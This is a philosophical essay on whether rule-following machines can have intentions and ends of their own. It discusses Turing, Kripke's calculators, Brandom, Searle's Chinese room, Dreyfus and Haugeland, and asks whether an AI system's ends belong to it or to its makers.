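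Turing denied that this tells us anything about whether people are machines, because it concerns only what he called rules of conduct, precepts such as "Stop if you see red lights" that people can act on and be conscious of. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as applied to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person without a complete set of rules of conduct might still be subject to complete laws of behaviour. Turing thought we could never search enough to say that no such laws exist.

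Okrent uses Turing's concession to argue that if having a mind has to do with following rules for what one should do in every situation, and nobody can produce such rules, then no formal rules specify what it is to have a mind. This isn't his best argument, because a program can always include an instruction for the cases that the driver's precepts don't cover in the traffic-light example. A car's program might treat red and green together as red, and the car would then stop. Whether it should stop would be a further question, even if somebody completed the list of precepts. Okrent needs Turing's distinction between conduct and behaviour, not the claim that the rules of conduct are incomplete.

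### The machine that breaks down

*Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise* (Gandon, 2019) examines a passage in which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein says that a machine's movements seem to be in it from the start. When we think this way, we forget that its parts might bend, break off or melt. A drawing of a crank and a piston shows how the piston is supposed to move. If a rod in the real machine bends, the piston moves differently, and we blame the rod, not the drawing.

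The philosopher Saul Kripke took Wittgenstein to be distinguishing a program from the physical machine that runs it. Gandon objects that Wittgenstein was thinking of ordinary mechanisms, and of a branch of engineering that treats their parts as perfectly rigid. But he agrees that the passage contrasts how parts must move in an ideal machine with how they happen to move in a real one. Kripke's argument doesn't depend on which reading is right. He presented it in 1982 as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*. Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) reports that Kripke defended the part about machines as his own view in a 1984 lecture.

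The argument starts with a person. In the version that Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that by "+" she has always meant addition and not another function, "quus". Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes this function with its own symbol:

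x ⊕ y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers fit both functions. Kripke rejected the suggestion that she meant addition because she was disposed to answer 125. He argued that a disposition concerns what she will say, and the question was what she *should* say. In a sentence that Gandon quotes, he asked whether the dispositional view isn't "simply an equation of performance and correctness". People are also disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic, and that doesn't make the mistakes correct.

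The same problem arises for machines. Burgess reports that Kripke spent much of his lecture on the fact that a finite automaton can add but can't multiply, because its storage is limited. So no pocket calculator gives the right product in every case, and every calculator eventually breaks, yet we still say that calculators multiply. The natural explanation is that a calculator would always give the product if it never malfunctioned or broke down, but whether it has malfunctioned depends on which program it is supposed to be running. If a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, it may be a faulty adding machine or a working quus machine. Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) describes the resulting circle. We have to discount a machine's breakdowns to find out which function it computes, and we have to know which function it computes to recognise its breakdowns.

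In practice we can ask the designer, which gives Okrent the kind of case he needs. Imagine three calculators with identical circuits, all of which show 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. An engineer designed one to add but made a mistake in the wiring diagram. A toymaker designed another to show 5 as a joke. The third formed by accident, or "just fell from the sky", as Kripke put it. All three would do the same thing in every circumstance. But when they show 5 for 68 + 57, the engineer's calculator is wrong, the toymaker's is right, and the accidental one is neither. So what a calculator would do doesn't settle what it should do, or even whether there is anything it should do.

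These calculators get their norms from their designers, so the case may not extend to a system that has norms of its own. Kripke thought the problem was worse for the brain, because no human being designed it and we can't appeal to a designer's intentions to say which of many programs it is supposed to run. Yet people do add wrongly. If Kripke is right, something besides their physical dispositions must make those answers wrong, and Okrent would say that it is their ends and the practices of their society.

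Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a minor addition to the standard account of computation is enough to escape the circle. One could, for example, say that a machine computes whatever it would compute if each of its parts always responded as it usually does. This identifies a stuck switch as a fault without mentioning a purpose, but it misses the engineer's slip, because every part of that calculator is responding as usual.

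Burgess raises another possibility, drawing on the philosopher David Lewis. Some functions may be more natural than others, independently of us, and our limited practice may pick out the most natural one that roughly fits it. This might explain how people mean addition by "+", but it would be a strange account of the toymaker's calculator, which isn't a failed attempt at a more natural function.

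Kripke's point also complicates step 2. If a switch sticks, the machine does something that its program doesn't prescribe, and we say that the machine went wrong. We are then using the program as a standard for the machine, not as a prediction of what it will do. This standard would supply the missing "should" only if the machine should run this program, and the program can't make that true.

A program can also meet its specification and still do the wrong thing. Smith describes a warning system that raised an alarm over a Soviet attack when the moon rose and reflected its radar signals, which the designers hadn't foreseen. Nobody launched a counter-attack, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith contrasts the incident with the American Defense Department's spending on methods to "prove programs correct". Such a proof can show that a program meets its specification,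 but the people who wrote the specification may have overlooked a situation like the moonrise.

### Must an agent state its rules?

The American philosopher Robert Brandom has an account of where "should" comes from, which he develops from Immanuel Kant. Kant wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *representation* of a law. Okrent reconstructs Brandom's argument in seven steps:

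1. Intentional states are those that can play essential roles in rational explanations of what an agent does.
2. The role that a state plays in these explanations fixes its content.
3. Rational explanations appeal to practical rationality, and an agent is practically rational just in case its acknowledgement of norms, and the conclusions it draws from them, move it to act.
4. An agent can acknowledge a norm just in case it can make the norm explicit to itself.
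5. A norm can be explicit to an agent only in language.
6. So no agent without language is practically rational.
7. So no agent without language has states with real intentionality, as opposed to the kind that an interpreter lends it.

If this is right, only someone who can state rules has intentions, and a lion stalking a buffalo doesn't want to catch it, though it may be convenient to speak as if it did.

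Okrent objects that acting for reasons can't always involve acknowledging a rule. As Wittgenstein pointed out, a rule can be interpreted in more than one way. The chess player's past moves fit the rule "move bishops diagonally", but they also fit "move them diagonally until your thousandth game, and then along the ranks". If she must acknowledge a rule to have a reason for applying "diagonally" in the usual way, she will need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end. At some point she must act for a reason that she hasn't stated to herself.

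Brandom's answer builds on the work of Wilfrid Sellars. Norms can be implicit in what a group does before anyone can state them, because its members treat one another's behaviour as correct or incorrect. On this view, an action is incorrect if others correct it. Okrent thinks something like this must be true of social rules. But it could threaten his own argument about programs, because correcting someone is also behaviour. If norms consisted in patterns of correction, a program for a whole community would determine both what its members will do and what they should do.

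Okrent's reply depends on what correction is. Presumably it involves reward and punishment. If we define punishment as any response that in fact makes the punished behaviour less likely, then whatever people do after a history of punishment is a result of that history. Okrent concludes that it all accords with the group's rule and nobody can ever break it. This conclusion is hasty, because one could instead define punishment as the type of response that *usually* makes behaviour less likely. A child scolded for talking in class would then have broken a rule even if the scolding had no effect on him.

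Okrent's other point, that people can try to punish someone and fail, is better. Suppose a teacher sends a boy into the corridor for talking, but he prefers the corridor and talks even more the next day. She was still treating his talking as wrong, and would have been even if every child in the school preferred the corridor, so that sending them out usually encouraged them to talk. Sending him out counts as a punishment because of what she was trying to do. If so, a group can have norms of Brandom's kind only if its members act for ends, but a lion can act for ends without being subject to any such norms.

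Okrent concludes that following stated rules rests on simpler goal-directed action, and that animals without language have intentional states. Brandom could accept the first claim and deny the second, since something can be necessary for intentionality without having it. But Okrent also has some direct evidence for the second claim. A hungry lion may crouch in the grass if she perceives that a buffalo is upwind, and circle round it if she perceives that it is downwind. To explain her behavior, we have to mention what she wants and how things seem to her, because she sometimes isn't hunting and sometimes misjudges where the buffalo is. Okrent also distinguishes lions from simpler creatures such as wasps, because lions adapt to new conditions and correct their mistakes. The player who put her bishop back also corrected a mistake, though she needed to know a rule to do so.

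Okrent's reply weakens his argument from "should". If the most basic "should" is what a lion should do given that she is hunting, then it depends on her having an end. Someone who thinks a whole program determines a machine's ends will think it also determines what the machine should do to achieve them. So the argument depends on the earlier debate about ends. It does show that an account of ends must explain how a system can get things wrong.

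### Can a program contain the norms?

In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, the formula O*A* means that *A* ought to be the case. In the standard version, O*A* is true in a situation if *A* is true in every situation that is ideal relative to it. *A* doesn't follow from O*A*, so the logic preserves the difference between "should" and "will". A computer can derive formulas like O*A*, which shows that formal rules can at least express norms.

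But a system can derive a formula about a norm without being subject to the norm. A program that prints "O(the bishop moves diagonally)" follows rules for handling the symbol O, and it could follow the same rules if we read O as "necessarily". Even on the intended reading, the logic takes as given which situations are ideal. We can use it to work out what follows from a norm, but not to explain why chess players are subject to that norm. One could use O to restate step 1 of Okrent's argument as a formal definition of having intentions, but that definition would not be a program.

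A harder objection to answer is that a program can contain its own model of what it should do and act on it. Turing described a learning machine that stores propositions, some of which are imperatives. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine stores the fact that the teacher said it. It combines this with the stored proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and classes the imperative as well established. The machine is built so that it then starts the homework. Turing distinguished these imperatives expressed within the system from the rules of the system. The rules that fix what the machine will do therefore include rules that make it act on statements about what to do.

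The machine resembles the chess player much more than the toddler did, especially if it also checks its behaviour against its imperatives. But its model of what it should do may be mistaken. Suppose a parrot learns to say "Do your homework now" in the teacher's voice, and the machine starts its homework in the middle of the holidays. It has done what its model prescribes. If it has still made a mistake, it has failed to meet a standard outside the model. We could add instructions for recognising parrots, but those could be mistaken too.

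The parrot could also fool a person, and nobody would infer that the person had no intentions. The example therefore doesn't show that the machine has no intentions, only that we can't define having intentions as containing such a model. If the machine should follow an imperative, something other than the imperative's presence in the store must make that so. Neither objection refutes Okrent's claim about definition, provided he is right that ends themselves don't reduce to what a system would do.

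### The Chinese room

In 1980, Searle used a thought experiment to attack the idea that minds are programs. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him Chinese characters on slips of paper, and he looks up the shapes and passes back the characters the book prescribes. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. He argued that programs are purely formal, or syntactic, whereas minds have semantics, since their states are about things. Syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, so programs aren't minds.

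Okrent points out that his argument has the same structure as Searle's but gives a different reason why syntax isn't sufficient for content. As he reads Searle, a state can have content only if consciousness is involved, and syntax isn't sufficient for consciousness. (The Chinese room story itself relies only on the judgement that the man doesn't understand Chinese.) Okrent's Heidegger holds instead that a state can have content only if its owner acts for ends, and that syntax isn't sufficient for that.

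Searle later argued that physics doesn't determine syntax either, so the physical facts about an object don't determine which program it is running. Burgess sees some connection between this argument and Kripke's. The three calculators illustrate it, since their circuits don't determine whether they are supposed to be adding.

Suppose the man in the Chinese room receives a slip that reads "Is the soup ready?" in Chinese, and he passes back the characters for "Yes, come and eat." Searle would say that the man doesn't mean this because he doesn't understand it. Okrent could say that the man is handling slips, perhaps to earn his wages, and isn't trying to bring anyone to the table.

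Searle's and Okrent's views can diverge if we put the room inside a robot, so that the incoming characters come from its cameras and the outgoing ones move its arms. The man still sees only shapes, and Searle held that adding a robot makes no difference. On Okrent's view it might, because if the robot takes the pan off the stove for the sake of serving the soup, some of its states may be about soup, even though the man inside doesn't know there is any. The rulebook determines when the robot takes the pan off the stove, but not whether it does so for the sake of anything.

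## Whether a programmed machine could still have intentions

A robot that follows rules could still take a pan off the stove in order to serve the soup, unless following rules prevents it from acting for an end. Philosophers who agree with much of Heidegger disagree about whether it does. Hubert Dreyfus thought it very unlikely that a digital computer would ever think, while Okrent holds that Heidegger gives us no reason to believe this. The American philosopher John Haugeland was confident that understanding requires caring about things, and that computers don't care about anything.

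### Rules for applying rules

Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the 1960s when students from its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory told him they were succeeding where philosophers had failed. Their programs stored facts and instructions as symbols that programmers wrote by hand. Marvin Minsky, who headed the laboratory, expected a few million facts to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought the hard part was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation.

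In *Hubert Dreyfus*, Brey (2001) uses the word "hot" to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a program has one rule that "hot" means high in temperature and another that it means spicy. It needs a third rule to choose between them, perhaps that "hot" means spicy if the text has just mentioned a peppery dish. But someone eating a peppery dish may also complain that the plate is hot. The third rule therefore needs a fourth to specify when it applies, the fourth will have exceptions too, and the series of rules seems to have no end.

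Minsky proposed organising the facts into "frames", which describe typical situations, such as a birthday party, and list what normally matters in them. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that a program would first have to recognise that it was dealing with a birthday party, and would need another frame for that. No list of relevant facts is complete, either. People betting on a horse usually consider its age, its jockey and its past races, but the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner, may decide the race.

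The regress resembles Wittgenstein's, in which a chess player would need a rule for applying each of her rules unless at some point she simply acted. A computer reaches such a point too, because its circuits respond to an instruction without a further rule for interpreting it, so the regress doesn't show that a computer can't apply rules. It does suggest that programmers who write rules for using a word will keep meeting cases in which the rules give the wrong answer.

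The mathematician Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of an "unthinkable fallacy", that of declaring a procedure impossible because he couldn't think how to carry it out. Dreyfus had argued that each word in a text helps to determine the context, while the context determines what each word means, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered that one could say the same of two equations:

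x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Each unknown depends on the other, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Papert also described a program by Adolfo Guzman that sorted the regions of a line drawing into separate solid objects. Where one line runs into another to form a T, the junction alone doesn't determine which region is an object and which is background. The program combined many of these ambiguous junctions to interpret the whole drawing.

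Papert was right that mutual dependence needn't be a vicious circle, though he admitted that computing with many mutually dependent variables raised deep mathematical problems. But equations are also easier than horse races because we know from the start which variables they contain. His better reply to the horse race was that the failures of small early programs proved little about larger ones. A program might play chess badly because it is a computer, or only because it has too little knowledge. Even Haugeland, who thought the hand-written approach had collapsed, didn't know whether any argument showed the problem to be unsolvable in principle, as he said in Haugeland and Pagondiotis's 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*.

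Trained networks largely avoid the regress. A language model's weights let all the surrounding words jointly affect how it handles "hot", so it has no list of rules for the word and no further list for choosing among them. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, defends Haugeland against enthusiasts for language models but grants that such models now meet the challenges that defeated older programs. These models are still rule-governed input-output systems, so the regress was a problem for one way of writing rules, not for rule-governed systems in general.

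Dreyfus thought that neural networks fitted his view of intelligence better than hand-written programs did, but according to Brey, he expected the problem of relevance to return when a network had to generalise. Someone who has only eaten apples indoors doesn't wonder whether they are edible outdoors, but a network has to treat the new case as similar to the old ones in the right respect. Brey concluded that a network that generalised as well as a person would need millions of processors and would have to grow up in something like a human body. Language models have billions or trillions of adjustable parameters, so size is no longer the obstacle it seemed in 2001. They also learned to handle ambiguous words largely from text, which counts against the prediction about bodies, at least for language.

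It doesn't follow that these models have intentions, because the argument from relevance was about whether a machine could behave intelligently. A machine might pick out the relevant facts every time without acting for any end. Conversely, the rat seemed to be pressing the lever to get sugar, even though it understood very little.

### Skill and the body

Dreyfus also argued that skilled people don't follow rules. *Dreyfus on AI* (Sharkey, 2023) reports Dreyfus's discussion of a chess player thinking aloud. The player noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, then began counting out moves and replies. Dreyfus said a program could do the counting, but that the player had first "zeroed in" on the promising part of the board. In 1986, he and his brother Stuart described how people become experts. Beginners use rules of thumb, such as bringing out the knights before the bishops. Grandmasters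 see what a position calls for because they have dealt with thousands of others.

It is a further question whether a machine has to become good at chess in the same way. In 1997, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though its builders had used the methods that Dreyfus criticised. Brey replies that chess is a special case because one can treat it as a search through a finite set of possibilities, which one can't do with medicine or economics. Perhaps so, but the match showed that a machine can reach an expert's results without an expert's intuition. (Papert reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus himself while one of his papers was in press.)

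How a skill feels is also poor evidence of how it works. Papert remarked that when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the discrete mosaic of his retina. Similarly, a grandmaster might be unaware of any rules while her brain follows some. Even if she follows none, a trained network doesn't need rules of thumb either. The argument from skill is therefore mainly an objection to building artificial experts by writing down what human experts say.

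Dreyfus's claim that intelligence needs a body is harder to assess because, as Brey points out, it could mean two things. It could mean that nobody can think without a body, which is implausible for abstract thought, since people can lose limbs or become paralysed and go on doing mathematics. It could also mean that intelligence can develop only with the help of a body, which is more plausible for people because children's first words and numbers concern things they can see and handle. Dreyfus suggested in the chapter *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior* that detached, logical thinking may derive from the involved forms of intelligence that we share with animals.

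Neither claim would count against a programmed robot, because it has a body. But Dreyfus also thought that a body matters because it has needs. Brey describes a shopper who locks her keys in her car. She may want the keys back, or the use of the car, or only to get home as soon as possible, and her goal isn't settled until she has weighed these against the cost of a broken window. When a program stores the goal "recover the keys", somebody else has already done this weighing.

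This objection also applies to trained networks. A network could learn from large amounts of text that people in the shopper's position worry about frozen food, appointments and broken glass. It could then give her excellent advice, although it wouldn't matter to the network whether she got home. Dreyfus's argument about needs bears more directly on intentions than his others do, because it concerns where a machine's ends would come from rather than how well it would pursue them.

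### Building a more Heideggerian machine

Some researchers tried to build machines that would avoid these criticisms. In his 2007 paper, Dreyfus explained why he thought they had fallen short.

Rodney Brooks, at MIT, built robots that relied on continual sensor readings rather than an internal map of the world, which could go out of date. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but he compared the robots to ants because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and learned nothing. The problem of relevance didn't arise for them because Brooks had already decided what they would respond to.

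Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that plays a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at one another. Pengi represents the role a block is playing at the moment, such as being the one close enough to kick, rather than tracking each block as a separate object. It treats any block in that role the same way. Dreyfus thought Agre had captured something in Heidegger that Dreyfus himself had missed, namely that a skilled person responds to what things are *for* and may not notice the things at all. However, a rule still determined how Pengi responded to each role, and the program, like Brooks's robots, never had to learn that something new mattered.

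Michael Wheeler, a philosopher, hoped to do better with "action-oriented" representations, which concern what to do here and now and leave out most other facts about the world. Dreyfus replied that a system with many such representations must still find the ones relevant at the moment, which was the original problem. He concluded that any solution that relied on representations would face the same difficulty. Language models now handle context well, so his conclusion was too strong unless nothing inside them counts as a representation.

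Dreyfus preferred a model by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded the brain activity of rabbits as they smelled things. When a hungry rabbit sniffs around and finds food, neurons that fire together in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives smells, become more strongly connected, by an amount that depends on how well the result satisfied the rabbit's need. When the rabbit later smells a carrot, activity across the whole bulb settles into a stable state, which Freeman calls an "attractor", whose pattern reflects what carrots have meant to the rabbit. Freeman found that when a rabbit learned to respond to a new smell, its patterns for all the other smells changed too. He concluded that the brain doesn't store fixed representations the way a computer's memory does.

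If Freeman is right, the rabbit doesn't have to search stored facts for the relevant ones, because its whole past has shaped how it responds to the smell. With every sniff, the set of attractors collapses and forms again, so the rabbit can switch from eating a carrot to fleeing if something more urgent turns up.

Dreyfus compares the settling of the olfactory bulb to a ball that rolls to the bottom of a container wherever it starts. The comparison casts doubt on whether the model explains how behaviour can be directed at an end, because a ball in a bowl was the standard example of something that returns to one state without having a goal. By itself, the attractor that the bulb settles into is not directed at a carrot either. In Freeman's model, the rabbit's hunger supplies the missing goal, since it affects which connections grow stronger.

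Freeman also ran his model on a digital computer. Dreyfus accepted that this was possible because the brain passes from one attractor to the next in discrete steps, which numbers can represent. So a rule-governed machine could carry out the approach Dreyfus recommended. He no longer objected to the machine's following rules, but he thought it would also need a detailed model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background, and that there was no chance anyone would build such a model.

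That prediction may be sound, but it concerns how difficult the project is and how closely the machine would have to resemble us. A tiger doesn't share our culture or most of our interests, and it still stalks deer. A machine with needs unlike ours might have trouble following a conversation about weddings, but it could still have intentions.

### Two descriptions of one machine

Okrent starts from Turing's laws of behaviour, the laws of nature as they apply to a person's body. Dreyfus had answered Turing that even if human behaviour follows causal laws, a computer program may not be able to embody them. Okrent agrees, but adds that a program might be able to. If so, a machine could do, in physical terms, everything a person does in the same situations. The person has intentions, which raises the question of why the machine wouldn't. Okrent can think of only two reasons a follower of Heidegger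 might give, and he believes Dreyfus has at times appealed to both.

One objection is that a programmed machine can't have intentions because intentions require consciousness and a machine running on formal rules can't be conscious. The objection holds only if both claims are true, and Okrent finds no argument for either in Heidegger. On Okrent's reading, Heidegger, unlike Searle, allows that the style of a thing's action might be enough for it to think.

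This answers the objection to Heidegger, but it doesn't establish that the machine has intentions. Sharkey, for example, follows the philosopher Bernard Lonergan in treating consciousness as central to thought. He complains that Dreyfus neglected consciousness and was therefore too friendly to neural networks, an approach that in Sharkey's view reduces intelligence to electrical events. Anyone who agrees with Sharkey about consciousness still has a reason to doubt that the machine has intentions. Okrent's claim that the question is open depends on his premise that a state gets its content from the pursuit of ends, not from consciousness.

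The other reason comes from Davidson, who held that no strict laws connect physical descriptions with mental ones. Suppose a man at an auction raises his arm. We can measure how far and how fast it moves, but to find out whether he is bidding or stretching, we ask which makes more sense given what else he believes and wants. Davidson argued that these standards are too different for there to be a strict law on which anyone whose body is in a certain physical state is bidding. We therefore can't infer that a machine has intentions from the fact that its physical behavior matches a person's.

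Okrent calls this quite a good argument and accepts it. It shows that running the right program wouldn't guarantee that a machine had intentions, but not that the machine would lack them. No strict law connects the man's muscles to his bid either, yet he is bidding. Davidson held that every mental event is a physical event, so he can't have thought that the absence of such laws keeps physical things from having minds.

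Okrent then argues that if there are no such laws, "acts in accordance with formal rules" and "acts purposefully, as it should given a set of social practices" are logically independent descriptions, so one agent's behaviour might satisfy both. He thinks we could find out whether any agent's does only by trying to build such a machine, or by trying to find formal rules that capture our own behaviour. If we found such rules, we would be such machines ourselves.

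Two descriptions are logically independent if neither implies the other or rules it out. For example, "is made of butter" and "can carry a train" are logically independent descriptions of a bridge. There is no contradiction in a butter bridge that carries a train, though butter is too weak for anyone to build one. So if Okrent is right, the idea of a machine with intentions isn't contradictory, but it remains open whether the laws of nature allow such a machine and whether engineers could build it.

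Okrent hasn't fully established that running a program is independent of having intentions either. Even if running a program doesn't *imply* having intentions, it might *exclude* having them. He answers only the two objections of this kind that he could think of, and there may be others.

The human case offers better support. Our bodies obey laws of nature, which describe what will happen, not what should happen, yet we act for ends. So being subject to such laws can't by itself stop a machine from acting for ends. An opponent has to find a relevant difference between obeying the laws of chemistry and executing a program. It can't be that a program handles symbols without regard to their meaning, because a neuron also fires without regard to meaning.

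This reply works only against the claim that following rules in itself excludes having intentions. People clearly have something that a thermostat lacks, and a given machine may lack it too, even though having it is compatible with obeying laws.

### The same machine in another society

Okrent argues that if intentions depend on social practices, as Heidegger held, then changing the society around a machine might change whether it had intentions, even if its behaviour stayed physically the same.

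Social surroundings help determine *which* actions an agent performs. Suppose a robot raises its arm at an auction to bid for a chair. If we move the robot to a country that has no auctions and show it the same sights and sounds, its arm goes up as before, but it doesn't make a bid, because nothing there counts as bidding. The same is true of a person who raises her arm in that country.

Okrent claims that a society's practices may also determine *whether* a machine has any intentions. This is much harder to accept when applied to people. A woman shipwrecked on an empty island still intends to find water. Heidegger's followers can say that she takes her society's practices with her because she grew up in them. But if her history is what matters, a robot that has taken part in auctions for years could take its practices with it too. An identical robot that came together by accident would have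 no such history, just as the calculator that fell from the sky had no designer.

Either way, nobody could settle whether a machine has intentions by examining its program and circuits or testing it alone in a laboratory. Two copies of the same program might differ in whether they have intentions, depending on where they were or how they got there. Asking whether a certain *model* of robot has intentions would then be a mistake, like asking whether a certain design of paper rectangle is money.

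Intentions would also seem to explain nothing. If the robot's arm goes up whether or not it intends anything, its intention doesn't explain the movement. Okrent could answer that the intention explains why the robot bid for the chair, and that in the other country there was no bid to explain. That answer is fair for bidding, but it would be very strange if a robot stopped wanting anything at all because the people around it had given up their customs overnight.

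The example of the hunting tiger offers a way to avoid this result. If pursuing ends is the basic requirement and social norms are needed only for intentions such as bidding, then moving the robot removes only the intentions that depend on custom. Whether the robot was pursuing anything in the first place depends on something else, and Haugeland suggested what that might be.

### Giving a damn

The third objection that Okrent didn't consider is that understanding requires caring, and no computer can care. Haugeland wrote in a 1979 essay on understanding language, which Lemelin quotes, that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

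Haugeland reached the remark by asking what a reader needs in order to understand ordinary language. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, repeats some of his examples. One is the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Bathtubs are often wet too, but nobody leaves a coat in one for that reason, so a reader uses common sense to see that "it" means the raincoat. Another is the story of Khoja, who sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock and suddenly comes free, and Khoja falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. To follow the story, a reader has to track both what Khoja thinks is happening and what really is. Haugeland's last and deepest requirement was a sense of self that experiences can enlarge or diminish, which he thought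 computers didn't have.

He later predicted that no system would understand talk about people unless it shared their "ego involvement", the way their view of themselves depends on what happens to them. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) replied that a system might understand ego involvement without simulating the processes behind it, and that even if it had to simulate ego involvement, doing so wouldn't give it any. A biographer can explain why losing a duel humiliated a man even if she doesn't care about honour. But she cares about other things, so her example doesn't show that a system that cared about nothing could do the same.

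Language models are a better test, and they seem to support the reply. Lemelin notes that their writing is often indistinguishable from a person's, and that they score well on exams that require interpretation. If they don't care about anything, caring isn't necessary for such performances. Lemelin thinks Haugeland's case still applies to them, because caring and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible. But Haugeland could point to the mistakes programs made with simple stories, and his defenders need a different argument for systems that don't make those mistakes.

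Haugeland gave such an argument in the 2006 interview. A state can be *about* something only if it can be right or wrong about it, and the thing itself must determine which. In science, his example, theories allow only some experimental results, but the experiments could produce others. Scientists' claims are worth believing because they run this risk. When theory and experiment conflict, something has gone wrong, and a person who didn't care about that couldn't be a scientist. Usually scientists resolve the conflict by further work, but sometimes they fail for so long that they have to consider giving up the whole theory. Haugeland thought that this too was a kind of responsibility, which at least some people take on at least some of the time, and that the distinctively human kind of intentionality depends on it.

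A program can do part of this. It can compare its predictions with measurements and adjust itself when they disagree, roughly as a network does in training. It can even have a rule for discarding one model and starting again with another. Haugeland would say that none of this amounts to caring about being right, any more than a torpedo that corrects its course cares about hitting the ship. If he is right, caring takes more than correcting errors, and we need to know what else it involves.

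Haugeland answered that computers and people can both act on rules that someone gives them, but only people can refuse to. A secure operating system can stop a lower-priority program from running, but the machine can't refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. He held that a person who refuses an order out of love or conscience is deciding who she is, and he called the suggestion that she too is just obeying a higher-priority rule absurd and even vile.

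This comparison is unfair to the machine because it compares the orders a soldier receives with the rules that govern a machine's parts. A soldier's orders correspond to a user's requests, and a chatbot can decline a request just as a soldier can refuse an order. The arithmetic that produces the chatbot's reply corresponds to the chemistry of the soldier's neurons, which he can't refuse to follow either. Turing made a similar distinction between the imperatives that his learning machine stored and the rules by which it operated.

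The chatbot doesn't necessarily take responsibility for declining. It may decline only because its makers trained it to, even though nothing about the matter is important to it. The difference Haugeland had in mind is probably real, but the ability to refuse doesn't capture it.

Whether Haugeland adds a condition to acting for ends depends on what "giving a damn" means. If it means being ready to abandon one's whole view of a subject, it is clearly an extra condition, since a lion circling a buffalo acts for an end without ever questioning her approach to hunting. Haugeland connected this readiness only with the human kind of intentionality, so he needn't deny that the lion has simpler intentions. Okrent's premise, by contrast, is about having any intentions at all.

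If it means only that the outcome matters to the agent, it looks much more like part of what acting for an end is. It is hard to imagine someone really trying to find a buried pipe when finding it doesn't matter to her. She might not care about the pipe itself and be digging for wages, but then the wages matter to her, and she is trying to find the pipe in order to earn them. People who say the corridor machine isn't really going for the coin often have something like this in mind. The machine steers towards the coin from any cell, but nothing has gone badly for it if it never gets there.

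Lemelin would object to treating care as one item on a list. He holds a "transformative" view, on which care changes what the rest of a system's abilities are. Until something matters to the corridor machine, it isn't pursuing the coin at all, and what we call its errors are errors only from our point of view. He contrasts this with "additive" views, on which we could get understanding by adding a feature to a system that already did everything else, so a caring machine would be the corridor machine with an extra part.

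The transformative reading fits a teleological account of action well, because it makes care part of what turns a result into an end. On this reading, it is also much harder to show by inspection that computers don't care, because there is no missing part to look for. Good performance doesn't show whether a machine cares either. That depends on whether things can go well or badly for the machine itself. It seems obvious that they can for a lion, since she will starve if she keeps failing, but the corridor machine's repeated failure disappoints only the person who wanted the coin.

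## Whose ends they are

When someone sends a machine down a corridor for a coin, the machine serves that person's end. If the machine has an end at all, it may be only in the sense that a can opener is for opening cans. Such an end is derived, because the system has it only through its makers or users. A system's own end doesn't depend on other people in that way. Okrent's argument requires ends that are the system's own, because if derived ends were enough, a can opener would already meet his first condition for having intentions.

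Comparing a thermostat, a wasp, a lion and a robot makes it easier to see what might make an end a system's own. The wasp comes from *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021), which describes wasps that fly towards the smell of TNT because their trainers have laced TNT with sugar. The robot carries dirty cups from café tables to a sink. Its makers trained it by trial and error, with a score that rose whenever a cup reached the sink. It finds its way around chairs, goes back for cups it has dropped, and drives to its charger when its battery runs low.

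The same behaviour can serve both a system's own end and a derived one. The wasp flies to a suitcase to get sugar, and its trainers send it there to find a bomb.

### Makers and users

The simplest view is that a machine's ends are those of the people who made it. Popa defends this view in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, using the example of a program that monitors people's mental health. When the program's information is unclear, it overestimates the risk that a user will harm himself. Popa argues that the software's workings can't fully explain this overestimate, because it makes sense only given the designers' goal of getting people to seek help. An advanced system might set goals for itself, but she counts these as sub-goals that serve what the designers wanted. For example, the café robot might learn to clear the window tables first, but only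 as a way of getting cups to the sink.

Popa extends the view to artificial organisms that could reproduce. Real animals have survival and reproduction as goals, but she thinks the research project's goals would explain why the artificial organisms had offspring, since scientists might find reproduction cheaper than building each generation.

That would explain why the organisms exist and can reproduce, but not what one of them is doing when it swims towards food. A couple might have a child so that someone can take over the farm, but when the baby cries for milk, she isn't crying for the sake of the farm. So a maker's purpose in producing something needn't be that thing's purpose in acting. Popa's main concern is who is responsible for what AI systems do. Designers may well be responsible even if a system's ends are its own, as owners are responsible for their dogs.

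An artefact is usually defined as an object that someone made intentionally for a purpose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software as a candidate. The thermostat and the robot are clearly artefacts, but it doesn't follow that they have no ends besides their makers'.

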